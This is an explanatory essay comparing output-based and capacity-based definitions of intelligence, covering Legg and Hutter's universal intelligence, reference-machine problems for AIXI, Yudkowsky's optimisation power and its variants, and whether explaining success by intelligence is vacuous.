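# Defining intelligence by outputs or by capacities

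## What the word intelligence can refer to

People ascribe intelligence to themselves, to animals and to some machines, but no definition of it has won general acceptance. Psychologists have argued about the word for over a century, and computer scientists joined the argument when they began building machines that play games and solve problems. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) lists some seventy definitions from dictionaries, psychologists and researchers in artificial intelligence (AI).

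Many definitions of intelligence are either output-based or capacity-based. Under an output-based definition, a system is intelligent because of the results or behaviour it produces, whatever goes on inside it. Under a capacity-based definition, a system is intelligent because it has cognitive capacities such as reasoning, learning and memory. In people the two usually go together, since those who reason well tend to get more of what they want, so the difference rarely matters in daily life. It does matter for unusual people, for machines, and for any claim that a system succeeded because it was intelligent.

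### Results, behavioural ability and cognitive capacity

The word "intelligence" can refer to the results a system has achieved, to its behavioural ability, or to its cognitive capacity. Behavioural ability is what the system would do across a range of situations, including ones it never meets. Definitions based on results or on behavioural ability are both output-based. Members of a chess club, for example, could rank differently on each of the three.

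Ana learned the rules of chess last week. In a club tournament, she moves a piece more or less at random against a far stronger player and happens to give checkmate. She has won, but she has almost no ability, since she would lose nearly every further game against the same opponent. Ben was a master in his youth and has given up the game for good. He would still beat anyone in the club, so he has the ability but produces no results. The club also owns a chess program that plays exactly as strongly as Ben. Ben recognises familiar patterns and thinks through a few promising lines, while the program works through millions of positions. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, discussed this difference in *Basic Questions*. He wrote that chess programs reached grandmaster level with fewer intellectual mechanisms than a human player has, by substituting large amounts of computation for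 understanding.

Two chess players can be equally strong only over a given range of situations. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) points out that if someone changed the rules of chess, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, whereas Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat him in 1997, would be useless until engineers reworked it. Over this wider range of situations, the difference in process leads to a difference in behaviour. But different processes need not always lead to different behaviour. A lookup table, which pairs every possible input with a stored answer, could in principle copy a player's moves with none of the player's thinking.

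Ana's win is a poor reason to call her intelligent, and people who favour output-based definitions generally agree. Legg and Hutter imagine a game in which a man lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or no?". The player wins a note by saying "yes". By the thirteenth note, a sensible player says "yes" without hesitation, not knowing that this time the answer will get them shot. Someone not intelligent enough to notice the pattern might say "no" and live. For Legg and Hutter, the sensible player still made the more intelligent choice, because they shift the definition from results to behavioural ability, meaning the ability to take actions that one would expect to lead to success.

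Philosophers call an ability like Ben's a disposition. It consists in what would happen under certain conditions, just as a glass is brittle even if nobody ever drops it. *Extended Intelligence* (2022) classes intelligence as a disposition but argues against calling it a capacity, because a capacity involves reaching some threshold of success, as with the capacity to make pancakes, while intelligence ranges from dismal performance to the best possible. "Capacity" in that argument means being able to succeed at something, whereas in a capacity-based definition it means the reasoning and memory that produce the performance.

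### Policies and utility functions

In agent theory, the mathematical study of systems that observe and act, the exact term for everything a system would do is its policy, a rule that fixes what it does after each possible history of observations. Legg and Hutter define an agent only as this rule, a function from the history so far to the next action, or to a probability for each action. They leave open how the agent arrives at the action, so the agent could be a program or a person pushing buttons.

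Their example is a game with two coins. In each round the player guesses how many heads will come up, and a correct guess earns a dollar. With fair coins, one head comes up half the time, and no heads or two heads a quarter of the time each, so the policy "always guess one" earns 50 cents a round on average, and no policy does better. Another policy is to guess one, keep count of the results, and switch if the coins look biased. If each coin lands heads with probability *p*, two heads come up with probability *p*² and exactly one with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), so "two" is the better guess once *p* exceeds two thirds. At *p* = 0.8, guessing two earns an average of 64 cents a round, compared with 32 cents for guessing one.

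Two players who follow these two policies and only ever meet fair coins will earn about the same, but their abilities differ, because the policies give different guesses for histories that never occurred. Two players who always guess one have identical policies, even if one has worked out the odds and the other is copying a friend. These players differ in cognitive capacity, a difference that is not part of their policy.

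Whether a policy is good depends on what it is supposed to achieve. A utility function assigns each outcome a number that represents how much an agent prefers it. A chess player might give a win 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0. If a policy wins half its games, draws three in ten and loses the rest, its expected utility (each number times its probability, added up) is 0.5 + 0.15 + 0 = 0.65. A father who would like his daughter to beat him might give a loss 1, a draw ½ and a win 0, and for him the same policy has an expected utility of 0.35. In Legg and Hutter's framework, the environment sends the agent a number, the reward, and they stipulate that the agent's goal is to collect as much of it as possible. They therefore don't need to ask what the agent wants, because whoever sets up the environment also sets the goal.

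### Why "ability to achieve goals" sounds like a capacity

Legg and Hutter condense their collection of definitions into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." Despite the similar wording, this ability differs from the ability to reason or remember, because reasoning goes on inside the agent and achieving a goal happens in the world. To tell whether an agent has this ability, an observer needs to know what the agent would bring about, but not how. Legg and Hutter treat intelligence as the *effect* of capacities such as planning and abstract thinking, and allow that capacities no human has might produce the same effect.

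Legg and Hutter keep capacities out of the definition because naming a capacity, they argue, only moves the problem. Lewis Terman, the psychologist behind the Stanford-Binet intelligence test, defined intelligence as "the ability to carry on abstract thinking", and they object that someone must now define abstract thinking. The objection has force but is not decisive. In *Defining intelligence* (1983), McCarthy accepts undefined terms from the start. He observes that physicists do not define the charmed quark by an experimental procedure, and that a theory of intelligence may likewise have terms that connect with behaviour only as a group. An intelligent entity is good at understanding its situation, and successful action may demonstrate that understanding without being the same thing.

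The labels in the technical literature add to the confusion. Wang's *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* describes any system by its percepts, internal states and actions, and sorts conceptions of AI into five perspectives, each with a formula. "Capability-AI" identifies intelligence with the set of problems a system can solve, so it is output-based despite its name. "Function-AI" covers the textbook list of searching, reasoning, learning and planning, and looks capacity-based, but its formula compares only the mapping from percept to action. Of the five formulas, only the one for projects that imitate the brain includes internal states.

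### Sorting the published definitions

Six definitions from Legg and Hutter's collection fit fairly easily under the three headings. They include Terman's, one by Marvin Minsky (another founder of AI research), two by the AI researchers J. A. Horst and H. Masum, and a statement that 52 experts on intelligence signed in the 1990s.

| Whose definition | Wording | What it names |
|---|---|---|
| Horst | "successful (i.e., goal-achieving) performance of the system in a complicated environment" | Results |
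| Masum | "doing well at a broad range of tasks" | Results |
| Minsky | "the ability to solve hard problems" | Behavioural ability |
| Legg and Hutter | ability to achieve goals in many environments | Behavioural ability |
| 52 experts | a general mental capability that involves reasoning, planning and learning | Cognitive capacity |
| Terman | "the ability to carry on abstract thinking" | Cognitive capacity |

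Even these definitions don't completely separate outputs from capacities. Masum may well have meant tasks that a system would do well if someone set them, and the experts' list includes solving problems, which is an output.

Other definitions don't fit neatly into either category. McCarthy, for example, defines intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world." Achieving goals is an output, but "the computational part" restricts intelligence to a process inside the system, presumably to exclude such things as strong arms. McCarthy therefore uses success to identify intelligence but locates it in the system's internal workings. In his next answer in the same text, he writes that there is not yet a solid definition that doesn't rely on comparison to humans, because nobody can say in general which computational procedures should be called intelligent. This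 supports the reading, since a purely output-based definition would not need to classify procedures.

The psychologist D. K. Simonton's definition also mixes capacities and outputs, but in the opposite order. It defines intelligence as a set of cognitive capacities, including memory and problem solving, that enable an individual to adapt and thrive. This leaves unclear whether a good memory would still be part of intelligence if remembering helped nobody. E. Boring's "Intelligence is what is measured by intelligence tests" could refer to the score or to whatever produces it. H. J. Eysenck distinguished three meanings: intelligence A for the biological basis in the brain, B for its manifestation in everyday behaviour, and C for performance on tests.

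Eysenck's solution has a well-known parallel in the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's work on probability. In *On the universal definition of intelligence*, Chen (2026) recounts Carnap's finding that scholars who attacked one another's definitions of probability were often defining different things. Some meant the degree to which evidence confirms a hypothesis, and others meant the long-run frequency of an event. Carnap held that no broader concept covers both. Chen nevertheless looks for one definition of intelligence that fits both humans and machines, which can succeed only if the meanings of "intelligence" have more in common than those of "probability" did. *Playing Taboo with “Intelligence”* offers a simpler remedy, replacing the word with the intended meaning. For example, two people may disagree about whether a falling tree makes a sound when no one hears it, but their dispute ends once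 one says "vibrations in the air" and the other says "an experience of hearing".

### Capacity without success

Raven's Progressive Matrices is an intelligence test in which the test-taker chooses the image that continues a pattern of simple shapes. Suppose a child finds the test dull, ticks boxes carelessly and scores poorly. A teacher who has watched the same child work out the rules of a new card game will attribute the score to boredom. The child's pattern recognition and memory are the same as they were before the test.

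In Legg and Hutter's framework, the environment sets the reward for correct answers, so a child who does not care about the reward does as badly as one who cannot see the patterns. They considered such agents and set them aside because, they argued, intelligence that an agent has no wish to use is unobservable and "of no practical consequence". A defender of behavioural ability can reply more convincingly that the bored child would solve the puzzles for a prize, which is also a fact about behaviour. This reply works, but someone has to decide that the situations that count include those in which the child is trying, and these cannot be identified from a single test session.

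Prizes help less when the problem is weakness of will. Consider a doctoral student who can tell any friend exactly how to finish a dissertation and badly wants to finish her own, but spends the year on crosswords. She already has the incentive. She fails to achieve her own goals across a wide range of situations, yet most people would still call her clever. Her advice is also an output, and an excellent one, but crediting her for it means counting the answers she gives and disregarding the goals she misses. Giving good answers is narrower than the ability to achieve goals.

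In ordinary usage, "intelligence" sometimes refers to success at tasks rather than to a capacity. *Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a reply to Wang, argues that his definition should give somewhat more weight to task success, partly because people speak of animals and human experts this way.

### Defining, measuring and explaining

A definition of intelligence specifies what the word applies to, a measure is a procedure that assigns a number, and an explanation gives the reason something happened. These are distinct, as the example of temperature shows. People measured temperature with thermometers long before physicists could define it in terms of the motion of molecules. That motion also explains why ice melts, which a thermometer reading does not.

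Legg and Hutter separate the definition of intelligence from its measurement. Their formal definition, a score summed over all computable environments, contains a quantity that no program can compute, so a practical test would have to sample environments and approximate the rest. If Boring's definition refers to the score on an intelligence test, it makes definition and measurement the same thing, and nobody could discover that such a test measured intelligence badly.

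Defining intelligence is hard to separate from explaining it. Wang defines intelligence as adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources, and considers it a strength of this definition that it explains many cognitive phenomena. Rapaport (2020), in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, objects that Wang has offered a theory of what intelligence is, not a definition of AI. *Intelligence as Computation* (2024) uses "cognition" for the mechanisms, meaning the algorithms and representations, and "intelligence" for the way these produce behaviour that solves problems and achieves goals, so cognition explains intelligent behaviour.

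Most speakers do not separate the two meanings so neatly. In the podcast interview *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo* (AXRP, 2022), Ngo, an AI researcher, described artificial general intelligence as AI that can roughly match people at many different tasks "because it's got this thing called general intelligence", which people have too. He immediately added that the definition was not very precise. It describes performance and then gives a cause for it. If general intelligence just means good performance on many tasks, the "because" explains nothing. But if it means a set of cognitive capacities, Ngo has stated a hypothesis about what humans and such machines have in common, which could be false.

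## Measures that score an agent by its results

A definition that scores agents only by what they bring about describes their performance without claiming anything about its cause. Researchers in agent theory have worked out two such scores in mathematical detail. Universal intelligence, the formal version of Legg and Hutter's one-sentence definition, rates an agent by the reward it would collect across all computable environments. Optimisation power, which the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2008, rates a single outcome by how unlikely it is that chance would produce one at least as good.

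### Why the measures leave out internal workings

Legg and Hutter call their approach "unabashedly functional". Their theoretical reason is that they want a single scale for people, dogs, flies, robots and chatbots. A definition that mentions only the signals between an agent and its surroundings fits them all, despite their very different bodies and senses. Their practical reason is that they want to build powerful machines, so they care about how well a machine works. If understanding or creativity improves performance in some environment, their score already reflects it, and if it makes no difference anywhere, they see no practical reason to care about it.

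Yudkowsky (2008) argues in *Measuring Optimization Power* that describing a system by its goals is useful when an observer cannot foresee its steps but can foresee a narrow final result. For example, if a friend drives you to the airport through a city you don't know, you cannot predict the turns, but you know where the car will end up. A measure for such cases has to compare the result with the agent's preferences, because the observer knows little else.

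### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter write the score of an agent with policy π as

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over all computable environments μ. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in environment μ, and K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment.

When agents are scored by total reward, which one ranks higher can depend on how many rounds are counted. Legg and Hutter compare a steady agent, which quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 in every round, with an explorer, which averages 0.2 for 80 rounds and then earns 1.0 in every round. After 100 rounds the steady agent has about 90 and the explorer 36. After 1,000 rounds the explorer leads by 936 to 900. Discounting later rewards would settle which agent did better, but each discount rate would give a different definition of intelligence. Legg and Hutter instead allow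 only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1, so the relative value of early and late rewards is already part of each environment.

The number of environments is infinite, so they cannot all have the same weight. Each environment's weight depends on its Kolmogorov complexity, K, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. Each additional bit halves the weight. A string of a trillion zeros has a low K because a short program can print it, while a long record of coin tosses almost always has a high K because no program much shorter than the record can print it.

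Legg and Hutter justify this weighting by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. Intelligence tests already rely on it. If a test asks what follows 2, 4, 6, 8, the expected answer is 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for the first four values of k, but then gives 58, which would not be accepted as correct. Under this weighting, an agent that expects simple patterns will do well on average.

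An environment can be complex without being difficult. One with a very complicated structure has a long program, and therefore a tiny weight, even if it gives the full reward whatever the agent does.

A toy case with three environments shows how the sum works. Agent A earns a reward of 1 in the first environment and nothing in the others. Agent B earns nothing in the first and 1 in each of the others.

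| Environment | Program length | Weight | Weight with lengths reversed | Reward of A | Reward of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 bit | 0.5 | 0.125 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 bits | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 bits | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |

A scores 0.5 and B scores 0.25 + 0.125 = 0.375, so A is the more intelligent agent. If environment 1 instead has the three-bit program and environment 3 the one-bit program, A scores 0.125 and B scores 0.75, so the ranking reverses even though neither agent has changed.

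Legg and Hutter check that the formula gives sensible rankings by going through a series of simple agents. An agent that acts at random ranks near the bottom. A basic learner does better. It keeps a table of what reward followed each action after each observation, and it takes the most promising action 90% of the time and a random one otherwise. But it fails in an environment that rewards only switching between "up" and "down", because it has no record of its previous action. A learner whose table goes back two rounds succeeds there. Both learners do badly on a playground slide where resting at the bottom gives a small reward every round, while climbing gives none until the ride down. The ride gives more than five times as much reward as two rounds of rest. An agent that plans two rounds ahead will climb, and it scores higher than both learners.

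Deep Blue scores below even the basic learner, since it does well only at chess, which is complex enough to have a small weight. Legg and Hutter do not know how people would score. They allow that a person might not score very high compared with some learning algorithms, because much of the human brain is specialised for the human senses. That would be a very odd result under a capacity-based definition modelled on human reasoning and memory.

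AIXI, an idealised agent that Hutter had described earlier, has the maximum score by definition, provided that it gives environments the same weights as the formula does. It considers every computable environment that fits its observations so far, gives the simpler ones more weight, and takes the action with the highest expected future reward. No computer could run AIXI exactly.

### The choice of reference machine

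Program length depends on the programming language. A language for board games might describe chess in a few symbols but need pages to describe a thermostat. To make K exact, one has to choose a reference machine, an idealised computer that can run any program, and measure program length in bits on that machine.

For many purposes, the choice of reference machine hardly matters. A program for one machine will run on another if a translator is added in front of it, so K can change by no more than the length of the translator. If a string has a complexity of a million bits, a 20-bit translator makes little difference. Universal intelligence, however, has K in an exponent, where 20 bits can change an environment's weight by a factor of about a million. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that a new reference machine can change the ranking of agents, but they expect the effect to be minor for highly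 intelligent agents, as long as the machines are simple.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that without some restriction on the reference machine, the choice of machine can change an agent's score by almost the full range of the scale. For any agent, there is a computable environment that gives no reward forever after that agent's first action and full reward forever after any other first action. One can choose a reference machine on which this environment has 99.9% of the total weight. The agent then scores at most 0.001, and every agent that begins differently scores at least 0.999. Even AIXI, which has the maximum score on the machine that supplies its own weights, can score almost zero on a machine chosen this way.

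The proof also works in the other direction. For any computable policy, including "do nothing", some machine brings its score as close to the maximum as desired. The decisive environment now behaves like an ordinary mixture of environments while the agent does nothing, and stops all reward once the agent does anything else. If this environment has enough weight, doing nothing is close to the best policy.

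Leike and Hutter call such a set of weights a dogmatic prior, because the threat of losing all future reward makes AIXI follow an arbitrary policy as if it were a dogmatic ideology. An AIXI that starts with these weights may never find out that they are wrong. While it follows the policy, the threatening environment produces the same observations as the ordinary mixture, so no observation makes the threat less probable. AIXI departs from the policy only if it expects almost no reward from following it. In a task that rewards each correctly predicted bit, a dogmatic AIXI could keep predicting only a third of the bits correctly, which is worse than random guessing.

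For agents with a finite lifetime, there is a machine on which all policies get the same score. Every program for this machine begins with a string of bits that scrambles the agent's actions. All scrambling strings have equal weight, so whatever the agent does, it should expect the same observations and rewards.

Leike and Hutter show that agents cannot be ranked without weights by using Pareto optimality, a condition from economics, because every policy meets it. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. If a rival does better somewhere, the two policies must choose differently at some point, and there is a computable environment that leads to that point, rewards the original policy's choice and punishes the rival's. The ranking therefore depends entirely on the weights, which are set by the reference machine.

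If somebody fixes the machine before looking at the agents, the score has content again, because the claim "A scores higher than B on this machine" could turn out to be false. But someone who chooses the machine after seeing the agents can put almost any computable policy near the top. It is hard to justify one machine over the others. Legg and Hutter suggested limiting the number of states and symbols in the machine's design. Markus Müller looked for a neutral average over all machines, based on how easily they simulate one another, and found that no such average exists.

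Another idea is to accept only machines with short translators to and from some standard machine. Leike and Hutter reply that this only moves the choice to the standard machine. Judging by their figures, the rule would probably also have to be very strict to exclude dogmatic priors. If a dogmatic prior keeps AIXI following a particular policy as long as AIXI expects that policy to earn more than a thousandth of the maximum reward, the translator from the standard machine needs at most ten bits. The translator in the other direction needs little more than a copy of the standard machine and a description of the policy, and a policy such as "do nothing" has a short description.

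Some rankings stay the same when the machine changes. If the translators in both directions are at most *c* bits long, no weight changes by more than a factor of 2^*c*, so an agent that scores more than 2^(2*c*) times as high as another on one machine also scores higher on the other machine. In the toy case *c* is 2, so A would have needed a lead of more than 16 to 1, but it led by only 4 to 3. With ten-bit translators the required lead is about a million to one. Agents rarely differ by that much, because environments that reward every agent regardless of what it does keep the lower score from falling very far.

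A narrower set of tasks also makes the machine less important. The AI researcher J. Hernández-Orallo developed the C-Test, which has questions such as "a, d, g, j, …" (answer: m), each with a calculated complexity. For every question, one rule that fits the sequence is much simpler than all the others, so a moderate change of machine does not alter the right answer. When people took the test, the results were reasonable. However, test-takers only observe and predict, and Legg and Hutter object to such passive tests because success in the real world takes more than being "an insightful spectator".

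### Optimisation power

Universal intelligence involves every computable environment. Optimisation power requires only one situation, with a set of possible outcomes and the agent's order of preference among them. How an observer could discover those preferences is a separate problem. Yudkowsky counts the outcomes that are at least as good as the actual one, divides by the number of all outcomes, and converts the result to bits:

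optimisation power = −log₂ (outcomes at least as good ÷ all outcomes)

If there are eight outcomes, the best gives −log₂(1/8) = 3 bits, the second best gives −log₂(2/8) = 2 bits, the fourth best gives 1 bit, and the worst gives none. The logarithm keeps the numbers manageable, since real targets can be extremely small. For example, someone shuffling the letters of a book at random would need far more than a trillion attempts to get a play as good as one of Shakespeare's.

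The formula scores what happened, so an outcome gets the same score whether it came from luck or skill. Scores also add up across independent tasks. A commenter on the post observed that a robot that solves an eight-state puzzle twice gets 6 bits, compared with 3 for solving it once, though it has not got better at puzzles. The commenter proposed averaging over the system's expected outcomes, which would make the formula a measure of behavioural ability rather than results.

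Yudkowsky defined intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", which requires an agent to hit small targets efficiently in many different domains. He did not equate it with a number of bits in a single domain.

He did treat a high number of bits as strong evidence of an optimising process, because the number measures how surprising the outcome would be without one. Another commenter objected that one also needs to know how probable the outcome would be with an optimiser. If any real optimiser would achieve at least 100 bits, a 10-bit outcome is evidence against an optimiser, even though chance does that well only once in 1,024 attempts.

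### The coin, the string and the song

One commenter imagined an AI whose only goal is that a certain coin will not land heads on its next flip. The AI vaporises the coin, then encloses a star in solar collectors to get enough energy to keep checking that the coin is gone. Despite this, it scores slightly less than 1 bit, because the coin would have failed to land heads about half the time anyway.

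The example shows that the maximum score depends on the goal. If chance achieves a goal half the time, no agent can get more than one bit for achieving it, however capable it is. Yudkowsky's post contains a possible remedy. If one knows the agent's utility function, one can rate its plan by how few of all possible plans have an expected utility at least as high. Very few plans make it as certain that the coin will never land heads, so the AI's plan would get many bits. But this requires a way to count plans, and the result will depend on the method chosen.

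A second counterexample compares two tasks that each require ten million bits of output. In the first, no two neighbouring bits may differ. Only two strings qualify, all zeros and all ones, so success gives 9,999,999 bits of optimisation power. In the second, the output must be a pleasant song when played as an MP3 file. Vastly more strings qualify, so success gives fewer bits of optimisation power. Yet writing a song seems to demand much more intelligence than the first task, which a few lines of code can solve.

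Yudkowsky replied that the string seems easy only because people see the short program at once. A mind that could not see it, but found singing MP3s easy, would disagree. For someone who tries strings at random and learns only whether each one passes, finding the string is the harder task. He concluded that impressiveness is a more complicated notion that one has to build out of optimisation power.

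The reply is consistent, but it leaves a large limitation in the measure. The number of bits indicates how hard a target is for a blind search, while intelligent agents do better than blind search by noticing structure, such as the fact that a constant string satisfies the rule. A commenter named David made a related point about landscapes. A searcher that only walks uphill will find the top of a single hill, but in a mountain range it may get stuck on a minor peak. If the hilltop and the range's highest peak are equally rare among the points of their landscapes, reaching either gives the same number of bits, though the range requires a better searcher. Yudkowsky answered that this concerned the effort of a search, which he was not trying to measure.

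Roughly speaking, the principle of least action holds that planets and other bodies follow paths on which a quantity called the action is smaller than on neighbouring paths. A commenter asked whether the principle is therefore infinitely intelligent, since it always picks out the best path. Yudkowsky's post implies that it is not. He writes that if a coin always comes up heads, there is no need to add that it *wants* to, because "it always comes up heads" predicts just as much. By this reasoning, something should be described as optimising only if there is no better description that leaves optimisation out. This rule excludes planets, because their paths follow from equations of motion. It also makes the label "optimiser" depend on the observer, as Yudkowsky accepts, because a sufficiently powerful mind could predict a human brain as a set of moving parts, without referring to goals.

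### Default outcomes and utilities

Counting outcomes treats them all as equally likely, and it doesn't work if there are infinitely many. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) replaces the count with a default probability distribution, which describes what would happen if the agent did not act or took some standard action. A score of two bits then means that the default probability of doing at least this well was one quarter.

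This makes the default distribution very important. A commenter on the post noted that a taco is easy to get in Berkeley and hard to get in a desert, so getting one should count for more in the desert. The default distribution can produce this result only if it already reflects how hard things are to get in each place. The commenter said that finding the right distribution is basically the entire problem.

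On the drive to the airport, the passenger is almost certain of arriving, so if the default distribution is the passenger's beliefs, the driver gets almost no bits for getting there. The driver must instead be compared with a car that turns at random at every junction. Constructing that comparison requires removing the driver's skill and leaving everything else in place, which is possible only if one already knows which part of the scene is the agent.

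Preference orderings also leave out how much better one outcome is than another. If three outcomes are equally likely by default, the middle one scores log₂(3/2), or about 0.58 bits, whether it is nearly as good as the best or hardly better than the worst. A utility function contains this information. But multiplying all utilities by the same positive number, or adding the same number to each, doesn't change the preferences they represent, so it shouldn't change the score either.

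*Towards Measures of Optimisation* considers two ways of using utilities. The first measures each outcome's utility relative to the worst outcome, then calculates the share of the default total that comes from outcomes at least as good as the actual one. The worst outcome can therefore affect the score even if it never happens. Suppose three equally likely outcomes have utilities of 0, 9 and 10. Reaching the best gives −log₂(10/19), or 0.93 bits. Adding an impossible outcome with a utility of minus one million raises the score for the same achievement to 1.58 bits. The second method, from the researcher John Wentworth, converts utilities into probabilities by making each outcome's probability proportional to 2 raised to the power of its utility. The difference in bits between two actions then equals the difference in their expected utilities, so doubling all the utilities doubles it.

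Before trying further formulas, one can write down what a good one should satisfy:

- Small changes in the probabilities or utilities never make the score jump.
- Multiplying all utilities by a positive number leaves the score unchanged.
- Adding a number to all utilities leaves the score unchanged.
- An action scores zero if its expected utility equals that of the default.
- An action with a higher expected utility has a higher score.
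- If an agent picks between two actions by a random draw, its score is the average of their scores, weighted by the probability of each.

Only expected utility meets these conditions. The last condition requires the score to be an average of fixed numbers, one for each outcome. The condition before it requires these numbers to rank all gambles as the utilities do. A theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern implies that the numbers must then be the original utilities, apart from a change of scale and an added constant. The condition about zero fixes the constant, so only the scale can still be chosen.

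In chess, for example, the unit could be the difference between a win and a loss. A policy with an expected utility of 0.65, against a default of 0.5, then scores 0.15. That score is reasonable, but it gives no information beyond the two expected utilities. The result doesn't quite rule out a more informative measure, because the unit may depend on the default distribution and the preferences in some clever way. A substantially new measure would probably have to give up one of the conditions.

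Yudkowsky's measure violates several of them when it is averaged over an action's possible outcomes. Take three outcomes with utilities of 0, 3 and 4, all equally likely by default. A cautious action always leads to the middle outcome, and a gamble leads to the worst or the best with equal probability. The cautious action has an expected utility of 3 and scores 0.58 bits. The gamble has an expected utility of only 2 but scores half of log₂ 3, or 0.79 bits.

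Scott Garrabrant, another researcher in agent theory, proposed dropping the averaging condition. His measure is the size of the smallest change to the default distribution that would make expected utility at least as high as the action makes it. He calculates that size using relative entropy, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. An agent that changes the world drastically for a small gain gets credit only for the small change that would have been enough.

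Garrabrant's measure does better with the vaporised coin. An AI that reduces the chance of heads from one half to one in a million scores about 9 bits, and one that reduces it to one in a billion scores about 14. Yudkowsky's measure gives about 1 bit in both cases. The song remains a problem, because relative entropy depends only on the probabilities before and after the action, not on how hard the action was to find.

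### Prediction and steering

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give a more recent definition of intelligence as two types of work, "the work of predicting the world, and the work of steering it". *Humans risk becoming tools in the hands of AI systems* (Matthan, 2025), a newspaper column about the book, explains predicting as guessing accurately what will happen, as people do when they expect the sun to rise in the east. It explains steering as taking actions that lead to a chosen outcome, as when someone follows directions to get somewhere.

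Steering corresponds to what optimisation power was meant to measure, while prediction has its own mathematical score. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, on the book's website, explains that AI developers train systems to predict by rewarding them according to the logarithm of the probability they gave to what turned out to be true. Honest forecasts have the best expected score under this rule. Suppose a forecaster believes the probability of rain is 80%. With logarithms to base 2, her expected score is −0.72 if she announces 80%, but −1.34 if she exaggerates and announces 99%, because a dry day would then lower her score much more.

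A definition of intelligence based on the logarithmic score of an agent's predictions is still output-based, even though prediction sounds like a cognitive capacity and in people usually depends on memory and reasoning. The score depends only on the stated probabilities and what happens, so a thermometer or a lookup table could get the same score as a meteorologist.

Yudkowsky and Soares's definition counts prediction and steering as two kinds of work, whereas in Legg and Hutter's formula for universal intelligence, good prediction raises an agent's score only if it leads to more reward. A system that foresaw everything but never acted on it would get no credit for its foresight under the formula, though it would be doing one of Yudkowsky and Soares's two kinds of work extremely well. Comparing it with a system that steers well but predicts poorly would require a rule for weighing prediction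 against steering, which the logarithmic score does not provide.

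## When "it succeeded because it is intelligent" explains nothing

Universal intelligence and optimisation power measure success without specifying what produced it. But in everyday speech, people use "intelligent" to give a cause. They say a company beat its rivals because its founder is brilliant, or a program won because it is smarter than its opponent. If intelligence is defined by outputs, these explanations may only restate the success they are meant to explain.

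Suppose we define an intelligent system as one that produces success. Then "it succeeded because it is intelligent" means "it succeeded because it produces success". This explanation is vacuous, meaning that no possible observation could count against it. If the system had failed, the speaker would never have called it intelligent, so the failure would not have proved the speaker wrong.

"Unmarried man" is a good definition of "bachelor", even though "he is unmarried because he is a bachelor" explains nothing. Similarly, Legg and Hutter can define an agent's intelligence by the reward it would collect across all computable environments, and rank agents accordingly, without circular reasoning. The mistake is to cite an agent's high score as the reason it collects so much reward.

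The charge applies more strongly to some output-based definitions than to others. Ana, the beginner in the chess club, won her game by luck. "Ana won because she is good at chess" is automatically true if being good at chess means getting results, but false if it means behavioural ability. A statement that can be false is not vacuous, but it may still be a poor explanation, as an old joke about opium shows.

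### Opium and brittle glass

Molière's comedy *The Imaginary Invalid* (1673) ends with a mock examination of a would-be doctor. The examiners ask him why opium makes people sleep. He answers that it contains a "dormitive virtue", meaning a power to cause sleep, and the chorus applauds. Philosophers still use the phrase for explanations that merely rename what they should explain.

How much the candidate has explained depends on what he knows and what he means. If he has seen one patient take opium and fall asleep, and concludes from that alone that opium has the power to cause sleep, he has only restated the result.

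He might also mean that the opium put the patient to sleep, rather than the late hour, the warm bed or the patient's trust in doctors, and that it would have the same effect on other people. This claim could turn out to be false. An experimenter could test it by giving opium to half of a group and an identical-looking pill without opium to the other half, without telling anyone which they had. If both halves slept equally well, opium would have no dormitive virtue.

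A modern pharmacologist can also describe the mechanism. Opium contains morphine, which binds to receptors on nerve cells and reduces the cells' activity. This explains things that the dormitive virtue does not, such as why a drug that blocks the receptors wakes the patient up. The joke works because the examiners should have asked for a mechanism, and the candidate offered at best a claim about where the cause lies.

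Explanations by intelligence can have the same three grades. If someone who has seen only one game says "She won because she is a strong player", the explanation just restates the result. If the speaker has watched her beat similar opponents for years and would bet on her next match, it attributes an ability to her. An explanation of the third grade would describe the mechanism: the patterns she recognises and the lines she works out. The same sentence can express either of the first two grades, depending on the speaker's evidence and what the speaker would accept as proof of error.

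In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), the philosopher Gilbert Ryle defended attributions of ability and rejected the idea that a hidden act of thinking must precede every intelligent act. If a stone shatters a window, "because the stone hit it" names the event that caused the breakage. "Because it was brittle" explains the breakage by a general statement about what the glass would do if something struck it, rather than by another event. Ryle called such statements "inference tickets" because they let us infer "the glass shattered" from "a stone struck the glass". He thought "intelligent" works like "brittle", except that intelligence shows itself in many more ways, such as noticing one's own mistakes and coping with surprises.

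Ryle's tickets are also valid for journeys that nobody has made yet, which gives them content that a restatement lacks, but they do not include the reason they are valid. A physicist can add that glass breaks easily because cracks spread through it with little resistance. This explanation also covers things that the word "brittle" does not, such as which treatments would make the glass tougher. Ryle rightly thought that everyday talk of brittleness or intelligence did not have to wait for such discoveries. But why the glass is brittle, or why a person is intelligent, is a further question that his account leaves open.

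### Intelligence as what the tests test

In *Intelligence as the Tests Test It* (1923), Edwin Boring argued that psychologists must begin by defining intelligence as "the capacity to do well in an intelligence test". This is the best-known definition of intelligence to be criticized as empty. Under it, "she did well in the test because she is intelligent" explains no more than the candidate's answer about opium if that one test is the only evidence.

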